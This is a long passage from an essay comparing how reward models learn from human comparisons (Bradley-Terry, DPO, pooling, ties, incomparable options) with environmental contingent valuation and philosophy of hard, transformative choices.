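Some choices change what a person cares about. The philosopher L. A. Paul examined such choices in a 2014 book on transformative experience, and her best-known example is having a first child. In her view, people can't know beforehand what parenthood will be like for them, and it may also change what they want. Someone who ranks a childless life first today might rank it last in five years, and would be sincere both times.

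Suppose Ana moves abroad after all. Before she leaves, she is torn. Ten years later she has new friends, rarely thinks of Ben, and ranks her new life far above her old one. Each ranking may accurately describe what she wants at the time. But we can't learn from either one whether moving was a loss to her, because the move changed the person who has to judge it.

This problem is normal for identity-constituting values, since losing them would, by definition, change people. If the Yavapai had sold their land, their grandchildren might have told an interviewer that they didn't want to live at Fort McDowell. An economist who relied on those answers would conclude that the family had lost little, while the man who said that his people would be no more might have taken the same answers as proof that he was right.

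Some of Paul's critics reply that people can learn from others who have already made the choice. This helps people who don't know what the choice will be like, but it doesn't address the change in their values. Richard Pettigrew proposed in 2019 that people should decide using a weighted average of what their past, present and future selves value. But someone has to set the weights, and if either the present or the future self sets them, the other can object.

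Even a less dramatic choice can create the preference it seems to reveal. Suppose Ana stays near Ben and, a year later, turns down a better post without hesitating. She may have preferred staying all along, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two other explanations. Choosing one of two incomparable options can lead people to appreciate it more deeply, which makes it the better one for them. And Chang holds that when other reasons don't settle a choice, people can give themselves a new reason by committing to one option. Friendships often develop like this. Ana probably didn't choose Ben twenty years ago because he was better than every other candidate, and he became irreplaceable because of what they did afterwards.

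### How much a fuller description can repair

Defenders of preferences typically answer many of these cases by describing the options in more detail. Someone who won't end her friendship with Eve for a million dollars but will move away for a better salary looks inconsistent only if both options are described as "money". Chang points out that the apparent inconsistency disappears if money received for giving up a friend and money earned in a job count as different goods.

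With enough well-chosen comparisons, this method can recover much that a single comparison misses. To find out whether Ben is irreplaceable to Ana, we can ask whether she would accept losing him if she gained an equally funny and loyal friend. To find out why she visits him, we can ask whether she would still go if her family never heard about it, or if Ben no longer needed her. People who visit out of love, habit or pressure will tend to answer these questions differently, so their answers can reveal their reasons.

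However, if the options can be described in unlimited detail, any behaviour fits some ranking. A man who chooses the river on Monday and the money on Tuesday might just prefer the river on Mondays. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make a similar point about utility functions: without limits on its form, a utility function could give the highest score to exactly what a person did and explain nothing. Someone therefore has to decide which details are relevant, and can't do so from the choices alone. We distinguish a salary from a bribe because we already understand what friendship is. For a relationship we don't understand, we would have to ask people why the difference matters, which brings back the introspection and discussion that Sen described.

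Describing the options in more detail also doesn't recover everything that is lost. Ana could know everything about both lives and still prefer neither. An accurate record would then need a set of functions, or a third answer besides the two options. And adding the insult to the description of the option doesn't make the billionaire's question less insulting.

Describing the options in more detail helps least when the choice changes the person making it. We could describe the job abroad to Ana as a life in which she will be happy and will no longer miss Ben. She can rank that option today, and she may put it last because she would no longer miss him. Ten years after moving, she might give the same fact as a reason she is glad she went.

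## What does a reward model learn from people's comparisons?

AI developers collect simpler rankings than Ana's and turn them into scores. The formula they use limits what the scores can represent, whatever the annotators had in mind.

### From a prompt to a trained assistant

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the usual procedure. Developers start with a language model that can already follow requests. They give it prompts, such as a message from a woman who has a job offer abroad and an 80-year-old father who lives alone, and it writes two or more replies to each. Annotators choose the better reply, following detailed instructions from the company. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI asked annotators to rank four to nine replies to each prompt, which gave 6 to 36 pairs for each prompt.

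An annotator's choice is only relative, because both replies may be good or both may be bad. Annotators often also rate how much better the preferred reply is. In its early work, Anthropic used an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so annotators could not record a tie. Developers usually keep only which reply the annotator preferred. Meta used the strength of each preference when it trained Llama 2, but stopped doing so for Llama 3 because the benefit had shrunk.

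Next, developers train the reward model. It is usually a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and a reply. Developers adjust the model until the replies annotators chose tend to score higher than the ones they rejected.

In the last step, the assistant writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring replies more likely. A penalty keeps the assistant's replies close to what it would have written before this step, because the scores are less reliable for replies unlike those the annotators saw.

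### The Bradley-Terry formula

The most common reward model relies on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If *r*(A) and *r*(B) are the scores of two replies to the same prompt, the probability that an annotator chooses A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))))

This is the logit curve from contingent valuation, with the gap between two scores in place of *a* − *bt*. Economists could divide *a* by *b* to get a price because each survey question named a cost. Annotators see no cost, so reward scores have no unit and can be interpreted only through the choice rates they predict.

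For each comparison, developers compute a loss, which is smaller the better the scores predicted the choice:

loss = −ln P(chosen over rejected)

The loss is 0.11 if the scores gave the chosen reply a 90% chance, and 2.30 if they gave it a 10% chance. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the average loss over all the comparisons.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. Let π₀(*y*) be the probability that the assistant gives reply *y* before the last step of training, and π(*y*) the probability afterwards. Let β set how strongly the penalty holds the assistant near its starting point. For any set of scores, the best possible assistant has

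π(*y*) = π₀(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*)/β) / *Z*

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to one. Rearranging gives *r*(*y*) = β ln(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)) + β ln *Z*. Since *Z* is the same for every reply to a prompt, it disappears when we subtract one score from another. Rafailov and colleagues put this difference into the Bradley-Terry formula and trained the assistant directly on people's choices. An assistant's score for a reply is then, in effect, how much more likely training has made that reply.

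Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is simpler to run than RLHF, and it did at least as well in the original experiments, which used models with up to six billion parameters. But DPO also relies on the Bradley-Terry formula, so it can represent only what a Bradley-Terry reward model can about people's choices.

### What a gap between scores measures

We can run the formula backwards to find the score gap that matches a given choice rate.

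| Annotators choose A over B | Score gap |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 75% | 1.10 |
| 95% | 2.94 |
| 99% | 4.60 |
| 99.9% | 6.91 |
| 100% | No finite gap |

The gap measures how consistently people choose, not how much the choice matters to them. Annotators might choose a correctly spelled reply over a misspelled one 99% of the time, and a tender reply to a grieving son over a callous one just as often. Both pairs would have a gap of 4.60. A gap of zero could come from people who don't care which reply wins or from people who care a great deal and are torn.

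Scores for different prompts can't be compared either. If we add 10 to the score of every reply to one prompt, the predicted choices stay the same, and Rafailov and colleagues prove that the best assistant does too. So we can't tell from the scores whether a question about leaving a father alone matters more than one about which font to use.

If people choose A every time, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the scores grows, so no gap fits best. The final gap then depends on when developers stop training and how they limit the scores. Lambert reports that developers usually train on each comparison only once to avoid overfitting. A commitment that people never break therefore becomes a large gap whose exact size depends partly on arbitrary details of training.

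A finite number is not necessarily a problem, since the formula with the living and the dead river used ordinary numbers to rank the river above any sum of money. However, *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024) shows that problems arise when developers use near-certain choices to predict comparisons that nobody made.

Suppose annotators choose a reply that protects a river over one that makes money 99% of the time, and a reply that protects a cemetery over the same money 98% of the time. Nobody compares the river with the cemetery. The formula still fixes a prediction, which is that 67% would choose the river. If the rate for the river had been 98.01%, the prediction would have been 50%, and at 99.99% it would have been 99.5%. (The rates come from Xu and Kankanhalli's example, although the paper prints 96% for the last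 prediction, which doesn't match its own formula.)

In Tetlock's terms, the reward model would be inferring a tragic trade-off, between two sacred things, from two taboo trade-offs, each between a sacred thing and money. People who refuse money for both reveal almost nothing about which they would give up to save the other, so the prediction depends on the few choices where someone took the money, some of which may be mistakes.

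Xu and Kankanhalli checked whether this also happens in a trained assistant. They used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, on invented preferences about dogs, cats and birds. In every dataset, the first animal beat the second 99% of the time. They varied how often the second beat the third and never compared the first with the third. Comparatively small changes in the data could swing the trained model's preferences from near 0% to near 100%, although some swings occurred where the theory did not predict them.

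Having people rank three or more replies at once makes the predictions more stable, but it costs more. Xu and Kankanhalli conclude that developers who don't do this must either accept the instability or weaken the strong preferences. Weakening them would make the reward model more stable by understating how firmly people hold their strongest commitments.

### One annotator and three replies

Incomparable options cause a different problem. Suppose reply A helps the woman with the job offer plan her move, and reply B helps her turn the job down and stay near her father. A+ is A with one more useful tip about finding a carer. An annotator chooses A+ over A 95% of the time. The annotator can't rank leaving against staying, so when she has to choose, she picks A over B half the time and A+ over B half the time, which is the pattern in the small-improvement argument.

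No single set of scores can reproduce this pattern, for the same reason that no single utility function could represent Ana's ranking. Training instead finds the scores that fit the data most closely. If every pair is judged the same number of times, each reply's total expected wins under those scores match its total in the data. A+ won 0.95 + 0.50 = 1.45 of its two comparisons on average, B won 1.00 and A won 0.55. If B's score is 0, A+ must be as far above 0 as A is below it, and a distance of 0.66 gives the right totals.

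| Comparison | Annotator's choices | Best fit |
|---|---|---|
| A+ over A | 95% | 79% |
| A over B | 50% | 34% |
| A+ over B | 50% | 66% |

The reward model therefore ranks A+ above B and B above A, an order the annotator does not hold. A million more judgements in the same proportions would leave the scores unchanged. If someone had added the practical tip to B instead of A, the model would have ranked the improved B first, so the tip determines whether a reply about leaving or one about staying gets the highest score.

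Further training can magnify the error. Suppose an assistant was equally likely to give A+ or B before this training, and consider only those two replies. By the formula for the best assistant, it will give A+ 66% of the time after training if β is 1, and more than 99% of the time if β is 0.1. DPO leads to the same result because it fits the same gaps.

A good objection to this example is that annotators compare texts, not lives. A fourth reply might say that neither choice is clearly better, ask what her father wants, and help her think it through. The annotator could prefer that reply to the other three without inconsistency, and a reward model could learn this preference from ordinary comparisons. Wang argues that AI agents designed as optimisers can't identify hard choices, but notes that large language models can at least describe a choice as hard. The distortion matters more when an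 assistant has to take a side or act on someone's behalf.

### Many annotators and one score

Developers normally train a reward model on the combined choices of many annotators, without identifying who made each choice. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the model's input. It might be an annotator's income, mood, or the instructions they were following.

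They proved that if every pair is equally likely to come up and the data are unlimited, a Bradley-Terry model ranks replies by their Borda count, which is the average share of comparisons that a reply wins. The name comes from a voting rule that ranks candidates this way. The three replies in the last example had average shares of 72.5%, 50% and 27.5%, so the Borda count ranks them A+, B, A, as the fit did.

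This rule can overturn a majority. Suppose 60% of annotators think the woman should go and prefer A to B, while the other 40% feel strongly that she should stay. A third reply, C, is a clumsy version of B. Everyone prefers B to C, but the 40% prefer even C to A.

| Reply | Share won against the other two | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A (go) | 60% and 60% | 60% |
| B (stay) | 40% and 100% | 70% |
| C (stay, clumsily written) | 40% and 0% | 20% |

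The best fit now predicts that 58% of annotators would choose B over A, when only 40% do. B gets this advantage because the data include a bad reply on only one side. Adding a clumsy version of A could remove it, so the model can't be relied on to give the minority more weight, even if they seem to care more.

In other cases the Borda count gives strong feelings too little weight. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on paying for college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for students from poor families. Suppose the information is worth 10 points to the 20% of users who need it and −1 point to the rest, whose time it wastes. On average it is worth 1.2 points per user, but it loses 80% of comparisons, so training would make the chatbot mention it less.

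A value that belongs to a small group's identity could disappear in the same way. If a reply about a sacred site mildly pleases most annotators and deeply hurts a few, each annotator still has only one vote per comparison. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from such comparisons, even with unlimited data on every pair. They also warn that favouring whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Under the Borda count, annotators can already gain influence by misreporting their preferences.

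Pooling is less harmful when people differ only by random error. If the errors follow the same distribution for every reply, the fitted scores normally rank the replies by their average value. This assumption is plausible for clarity or correct spelling, but much less so for replies about religion or family duty, where differences between people depend on what the reply recommends. Yet Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) write in *Position* that developers train reward models to predict the majority's choice, and that they filter out or give less weight to items on which annotators disagree a lot.

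### Changing the question or the model

The simplest fix is to let annotators declare a tie. Arena, a public website where people compare chatbots, allows this, and *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) adapts DPO to such data. But a tie option doesn't distinguish "these are equally good" from "I can't rank these", and a model that gives each reply a single score can't fully represent the second judgment.

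To see why, suppose an annotator reports a tie whenever two scores differ by no more than *t*. Scores can fit her judgments of A, B and A+, because B's score can be midway between the other two and within *t* of each. But no scores fit once we add B+, a slight improvement on B that she also can't rank against A or A+. She prefers A+ to A and B+ to B, so each improved reply must outscore its plain version by more than *t*, and the combined score of A+ and B+ must exceed that of A and B by more than 2*t*. But she also ties A+ with B and B+ with A, which limits the same difference to at most 2*t*.

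A separate button for "I can't rank these" would at least let people record the right answer, but developers would still have to decide how to use those responses. If they left those pairs out, the model would learn that A+ beats A and B+ beats B, and would rank the omitted pairs based on whatever other comparisons it was trained on.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose giving each reply a range of possible scores instead of one. They tested this on an Anthropic dataset in which some annotators had judged which reply was more helpful and others which was less harmful. Using one version of their method, they estimated that the text of the replies accounted for 89% of the variation in scores in the helpfulness data and 77% in the harmlessness data, but only 53% when they mixed the two. The drop revealed that the scores also depended on something other than the text, even though the model had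 no information about which criterion each annotator had used.

They also used the ranges to make the scores more cautious. They tested this on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick an assistant into giving harmful help. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixed data scored the harmful reply higher for 25% of the jailbreaks. Another version of their method, which scored each reply by the bottom of its range, did so for 13%. It was 66% accurate on helpfulness, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

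This method can also reproduce the choices of the annotator who is torn between leaving and staying, if B's score is equally likely to fall far above or far below the scores of both A and A+. But this puts all the uncertainty on B, the advice to stay, when the annotator is no more unsure about staying than about leaving. The method does this because it treats the scores of different replies as independent, and if A and A+ both had wide ranges, A+ would not reliably beat A. A developer who then chose the cautious scores would push the assistant away from advice to stay for no good reason.

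A reward model could also give each reply several scores, such as one for family and one for career. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list such vector-valued utilities among the ways to model incomplete preferences. Like the set of functions that represented Ana's ranking, they can leave A and B unranked while still putting A+ above A. But reinforcement learning normally needs a single number, so developers have to combine the scores, and the weights they choose determine how much a higher career score makes up for a lower family score.

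Another option is to keep every reply that no other reply beats on all the scores. Wang objects that this treats very different cases alike. Preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake could both pass the test, because the cake is better in one respect. So the test can rule out an option when an improved version of it is available, but it can't distinguish hard choices from easy ones.

Personalised reward models address the problem of pooling by estimating what each person would prefer, instead of giving one score for everyone. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey with the same title as Lambert's book, cites several recent papers on annotators who differ, including one on "low-rank" models. Such models treat each person's scores as a mixture of a few shared patterns, so they can estimate a new person's mixture from a limited number of comparisons.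 Personalisation would help the students who need the grant, but not the torn annotator, because a personal Bradley-Terry model would still give her a complete ranking. Ghafouri and colleagues also question whether annotators always have stable preferences for a personalised model to learn.

In the approach that best fits the torn annotator, developers don't score individual replies. They train a model to predict the winner of each pair directly, and then look for an assistant whose replies win at least half the time against any alternative. Such an assistant is called a von Neumann winner. Rafailov and colleagues mention this standard, which comes from earlier research, and Rémi Munos and colleagues have applied a similar idea to language models. In the example, the standard matches what the annotator thinks. A+ and B both meet it, as does any mixture of them, while A fails because it loses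 to A+.

Such models can also handle intransitive preferences, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If each of these preferences holds two thirds of the time, a Bradley-Terry model gives all three options the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. Xu and Kankanhalli acknowledge that their results don't apply to such preferences. But a model of pairs still doesn't record anyone's reasons, and when fitted to pooled choices, it can't distinguish one person who is torn from two people who disagree.

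### Principles in writing

Human comparisons are now only one of the ways developers shape an assistant. Developers also train it to imitate good answers and reward it for solving problems whose results a program can check, such as those in mathematics. AI models make many of the comparisons, although Lambert reports that leading companies still see human preference data as a competitive advantage.

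Developers can also use written principles. In Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic published in 2022, a model criticises and revises its own answers according to a principle, and developers train it on the revised versions. In a second stage, a model judges which of two replies better follows a principle, and these judgements replace human choices in training a reward model. However richly the principle is worded, the reward model is still told only which reply was preferred, as it is with human comparisons.

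The early principles were short instructions, such as checking whether an answer encouraged violence. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) is much fuller, and Lambert describes the company's newer texts as explaining the reasons behind their principles. Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that Anthropic uses the constitution directly in training, both to produce synthetic data and to rank responses. A model that learns from text guided by the constitution can pick up what it says about honesty, for example, without anyone first turning honesty into a score.

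OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for how its models should behave. According to Lambert, OpenAI first shared the Spec in 2024 and has kept updating it. The company has trained reasoning models to refer to its written policies on safety and behaviour, a method it calls deliberative alignment.

A written principle can state things that a comparison can't, such as that an assistant shouldn't treat a friendship as something with a price, or that it should leave a choice between a job and a father to the person who has to make it. But companies write these principles, and a general principle about care doesn't cover what a particular father means to his daughter. Lambert also points out that outsiders don't know how much effort companies put into making their models follow the principles. If an assistant advises the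 daughter to take the job, nobody outside the company can tell whether the advice came from a principle, from annotators' choices, or from how a formula filled the gaps between those choices.

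## Does the critique of environmental valuation apply to AI training data?

Critics of contingent valuation argued that surveys put unlike things on one scale, that the question itself offended some people, that researchers excluded people who objected, and that the total didn't show who had lost what. Reward modelling resembles contingent valuation in some of these respects but not others.

| | Contingent valuation | Training a reward model |
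|---|---|---|
| What people compare | Life with a plan and a bill, and life without either | Two replies to the same request |
| Common scale | Money | A score with no unit |
| Who answers | A sample of the households that would pay | Paid annotators who follow a company's guidelines |
| Refusals | Researchers usually drop protesters | Developers usually drop ties and "neither" answers |
| Pooling | Average payment times number of households | One score fitted to everyone's choices |
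| Use | A figure for a court or a government to consider | A target that further training pushes the assistant towards |

### Nothing of the annotator's is for sale

The analogy is weakest on what people stand to lose. A household that votes for a river plan may have to pay for it, and the Yavapai could have lost their valley. An annotator who compares two replies to a woman with a job offer abroad and an elderly father gives up neither. So annotation has nothing like the gap between willingness to pay and willingness to accept. It also lacks the insult in the billionaire's offer, because nobody is offering the annotator anything. We expect few annotators to protest, but their silence wouldn't show that they think fathers and salaries are interchangeable.

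Nobody names a price either, which removes the most famous objection to the surveys. The deeper objection remains, because a reward model still gives each reply a single number, which puts family and career on one scale. Economists at least publish their figures, so anyone who thinks $30 a household is too little for a bay can object, but nobody can look up how a reward model weighs family against career.

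Annotators also have a different role from survey respondents, because they judge how an assistant should treat somebody else rather than report what they themselves would pay. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a public dataset of about 40,000 comparisons from the chipmaker NVIDIA. More than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions worked on it, justifying each choice in a sentence or two. When researchers used a language model to classify such justifications for *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), an earlier dataset in the series, it classified 90.1% as mentioning qualities close to those in the guidelines, such as correctness and clarity.

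Preference data record what annotators consider a good reply by the company's criteria, not what they value in their own lives. This could help with relational values, because an annotator can notice that a reply treats someone's father as a scheduling problem without having to put a price on her own father. But the people whose relationship is at stake may be missing from the data. A survey about the Whanganui River would normally sample New Zealanders, whereas nothing ensures that a preference dataset includes anyone from Whanganui Iwi.

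*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) argues that a reward model trained on labels from unrepresentative contractors reflects their preferences, combined by an implicit rule, rather than society's. The InstructGPT team acknowledged that its procedure aligned the model to "a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)".

Environmental valuation surveys are better suited to combining different people's values than AI preference data is. Economists expect people to value a river differently, and someone who cares more can name a larger sum. Annotators usually can't show how much they care, and *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) rejects the idea that their choices are just noisy estimates of a common truth when their values legitimately differ. A court can also disregard a doubtful survey figure, whereas a mistake in the reward score can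 affect everyone who uses the assistant.

### What the model brings with it

The most important difference between environmental valuation and AI training favours AI. A reward model starts out as a language model trained on a vast amount of writing about friendship, grief and home, whereas the curve that economists fit to survey votes contains no information about what a river is. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who criticise reliance on preferences, accept that such models may have learned roughly what many evaluative concepts mean. A reward model might therefore generalise from a few choices about fathers to a case about a sister in a way that people would endorse.

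But models already have value biases from pretraining when they start learning from human preferences. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading reward models that anyone can download, some built on Google's Gemma and others on Meta's Llama. They had each model score every word in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One Gemma-based model scored variants of "Love" highest and a Llama-based one scored variants of "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same human preferences.

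The difference held across the ten models. On average, five of the ten top-scoring words for the Gemma group concerned relationships with others, and none concerned individual achievement or freedom. For the Llama group, an average of 3.67 concerned relationships and 2.33 concerned achievement or freedom. Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the underlying language models before any preference training. When they trained their own reward models on identical data, the difference was hard to remove.

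We can infer little from one-word answers about how a model would score a long reply to the woman with the job offer. Still, if a reward model favours relationships, we can't assume that the annotators taught it to. In a survey, the equivalent would be a formula that was biased towards a particular value for rivers before anyone had responded.

### Ties, "neither" and other missing answers

Since the early days of the method, researchers have discarded the answers of people who can't compare the options. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), people watched pairs of short clips and could prefer one, call them equally good, or say they couldn't compare them. The researchers split the weight of an "equally good" answer between the two clips and left "unable to compare" answers out of the database.

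Later annotators have often had fewer options. According to *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025), few human preference datasets allow indifference, because it seems to carry no useful information about either reply. For HelpSteer3, annotators rated their preference on a six-point scale with no midpoint, or answered "Neither response is valid". If any of the three to five annotators gave that answer, Wang and colleagues removed the comparison. Otherwise, they kept the three judgements that agreed most, and dropped the comparison if those were still far apart. They reasoned that the task was "overly subjective" or that someone had missed something. When the average rounded to zero, they published the comparison but did not train reward models on it.

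Choosing "Neither response is valid" is probably not a protest in the economists' sense, since an annotator could choose it just because both replies are bad. The rule about disagreement is more worrying, because we would expect sincere annotators to disagree widely about replies on religion or family duty in particular.

People often declare a tie when they have the option. *DIAL* (2026), a study of AI judges, used 7,738 human votes from Chatbot Arena, the public comparison site. Its analysis excluded 814 ties and 1,494 "both bad" votes, 30% of the total, although counting ties as half a win for each side led to the same broad conclusions. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) also leaves out ties, even though it aims to preserve disagreement between annotators.

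Most of the missing 30% probably weren't people who found the replies incomparable, which makes their absence less alarming. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined three sets of votes from the same site, in which 30% to 40% were draws, in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*. They had a language model rate 3,000 of the requests for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 37% more likely for the easiest requests and 35% more likely for the most objective ones. If two chatbots both name the capital of France correctly, for example, a voter has no reason to prefer either reply. The most subjective requests produced fewer draws than usual.

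*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) adds that ties are more common between chatbots that win about equally often against each other, with a median rate of 21.1%. Tang and colleagues found almost no such link when they used the chatbots' overall ratings instead. Neither result suggests that people who voted for a tie were usually torn between conflicting values. But people who are torn may pick a side, and their votes then look like ordinary preferences. Buttons for "tie", "both bad" and "neither valid" can't show how many people do this.

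A reward model doesn't reliably flag contested cases either. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) tested whether a small gap between the model's scores for two responses indicates that annotators disagreed. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, standard Bradley-Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49.

### A button for "I can't compare these"

*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) proposes treating "incomparable" as information. It extends the Bradley-Terry formula to four possible answers, each with its own score. The score for preferring a reply grows with its total advantage across the objectives, while the score for "incomparable" grows with how unevenly the advantages are spread. Here is what the formula predicts for two objectives, family and career, under simple settings, with the score for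 a tie fixed at 1 and the other two settings at 1 and 0.

| A's advantage on family and on career | A is better | B is better | Tie | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 84% | 0% | 11% | 4% |
| 0 and 0 | 17% | 17% | 48% | 17% |
| 3 and −3 | 1% | 1% | 4% | 94% |

In the last two rows the advantages add up to zero, so a model that used only the total would treat them alike. This model distinguishes two similar replies from two that are each better on a different objective. But developers have to decide in advance how many objectives there are. Drago and colleagues also prove that no model with the properties they want has a convex loss (one in which every local minimum is a global minimum), so training may settle on a poor solution. And, as with other models that use several scores, someone still has to decide between the objectives.

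The philosopher Kangyu Wang doubts that such a button would work. Few people have the concept of incomparability, and annotators would have to distinguish it from indifference and from not knowing. It would be hard to train large numbers of annotators to do this, and a small group of experts would not represent the public.

This objection is fair, but annotators may not need to understand incomparability, because the small-improvement test uses only ordinary comparisons. If an annotator rates responses A and B as tied, a developer can add a useful tip to A and see whether she then prefers A. The test takes extra questions and could fail if she doesn't notice the tip.

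### Noise, or people who are torn?

Valuation surveys can identify many protesters by asking people why they won't pay, but an annotator with no opinion usually just gives an answer. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should check whether answers express preferences before deciding how to combine them. They distinguish four types of response, illustrated here with examples from PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot replies. In each example, the same person rated the same reply more than once.

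| Type | What lies behind the answer | Example | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No real view | An exchange of greetings: 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A view formed on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral reply on whether Kanye is a good role model: 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artefact | A failure of the task, such as careless reading | A reply that merely repeated the prompt: 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
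| Genuine preference | A real attitude, perhaps still unsettled | A reply agreeing that no insurrection leader can be a good person: 63 and 85 | Use it for training |

Ghafouri and colleagues classed 25 of 44 such cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as genuine. They had selected cases in which the scores differed by at least 15 points, so these proportions don't show how common non-attitudes are in PRISM as a whole.

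Their second dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings from 0 to 100 of how harmful a request to an AI system is. One annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. Across three pairs of requests with equivalent meanings, 16.7% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points. For 18.6% of the requests, filtering out highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether the request was harmful.

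As in the surveys, the result depends on who is removed. The more consistent half of the annotators rated requests as 13.2 points more harmful on average than the other half. Ghafouri and colleagues describe this difference as the effect of filtering, but if the two halves supplied similar numbers of ratings, removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

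Part of the link could also be an artefact of the scale. Someone who rates every dangerous-sounding request 100 can't be inconsistent in the way that someone with room to vary in the middle of the scale can. A filter could then favour people with absolute views over people who weigh each case. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce better reward models.

In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) give a mathematical reason to think that a filter could also remove people who find the options incomparable. They imagine a rational person with two sets of values who has to choose between options she can't rank. To choose, she puts some weight on each set, and the weight varies slightly from one occasion to the next.

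Staying near Ben scored 8 on Ana's function that favours friends and 5 on the one that favours work, and the post abroad scored 5 and 8. If she puts a weight of 0.55 on friends, staying wins by 6.65 to 6.35. If she puts 0.45 on friends the next day, the post abroad wins by the same margin. If each answer is equally likely every time, she will contradict herself on half of all repeats, as often as someone who clicks at random. Benavoli and colleagues prove that she will look imperfectly rational to a system that assumes she has a single utility function.

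However, she would never reverse her choice between the post with the extra $500 and the post without it, because the raise improves the score at any weight, whereas a random clicker would reverse that choice too. A filter based on overall inconsistency doesn't distinguish between them, but developers could do so by including pairs in which one reply is a slightly improved version of the other among the repeated questions. Ghafouri and colleagues use a related check in PluriHarms. If someone rates the clearly less harmful of two requests as much more harmful, they treat this as a sign of a non-attitude. Only 7.9% of the ratings on such pairs failed the check.

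Such a filter probably removes mostly noise from these two datasets, or at least not clashes of deep values, since few people are torn about a greeting or about sabotaging a reactor. Under the four-part scheme, a torn annotator would most likely count as having a constructed preference, which Ghafouri and colleagues would keep and treat with caution. A simple filter is more dangerous for questions such as whether to leave an ageing parent, where the people who find the choice hardest may have thought about it most.

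### Preferences as a stand-in for values

A broader critique targets the use of preferences in the first place. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call the dominant approach to AI alignment "preferentist" and break it down into four claims:

- People's behaviour can be modelled as roughly maximising the satisfaction of their preferences.
- Rational agents maximise expected utility, and AI systems should do the same.
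- An AI system that serves one person should satisfy that person's preferences.
- An AI system that serves many people should satisfy their preferences combined.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' objection to the first claim matters most for relational values. Preference is a thin concept because it conveys only that one option is better. "Loyal" and "cruel" are thick concepts because they also describe what the option is like. They suggest modelling a decision in three stages, in which a person evaluates the options under several thick concepts, tries to put the results on a common scale, and then decides. The second stage can fail, leaving the options unranked. Such a model could represent Ana's visit to the hospital as both loyal and inconvenient, not just as better than staying at home.

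They present this as a research agenda and concede that utility functions are useful because they are compact. A complete list of someone's comparisons would be enormous and offer little guidance in a new situation. They also consider reward learning suitable for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade off their values. For general-purpose assistants, they want developers to aim at agreed standards for the role of a good assistant.

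Wang replies that such standards can conflict and produce hard choices too. Preference data are also abundant and come from ordinary people, whereas many of the alternatives rely more on experts. Wang suggests running several reward models that weigh the same objectives slightly differently. If all the models score one option highest, the system prefers it, and if their rankings conflict, the system treats the choice as hard. This would implement Ana's set of functions in a machine, but Wang hasn't tested it, and someone would have to decide which weights are acceptable. Wang's argument also applies less clearly to language models than to systems such as the planner in a self-driving car.

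In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) goes further, arguing that no amount of additional behavioural data would show whether a recorded choice expressed a deep commitment or a whim. This is too strong, since well-chosen comparisons can help tell motives apart, as they could with Ana's reasons for visiting Ben. Spizzirri relies on David Hume's principle that facts about what people do can't establish what they ought to do. That principle applies equally to the most careful interview, and a developer can learn what people value without proving that they are right to value it.

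Preferentism was common in the papers that Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*. They gathered 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite any of four influential papers, and kept the 94 that dealt substantially with aligning AI with values. Of these, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values, 79% neither defined nor described values, and 91% did not specify whose values they meant. They judged that 66% described values thinly and 3% thickly.

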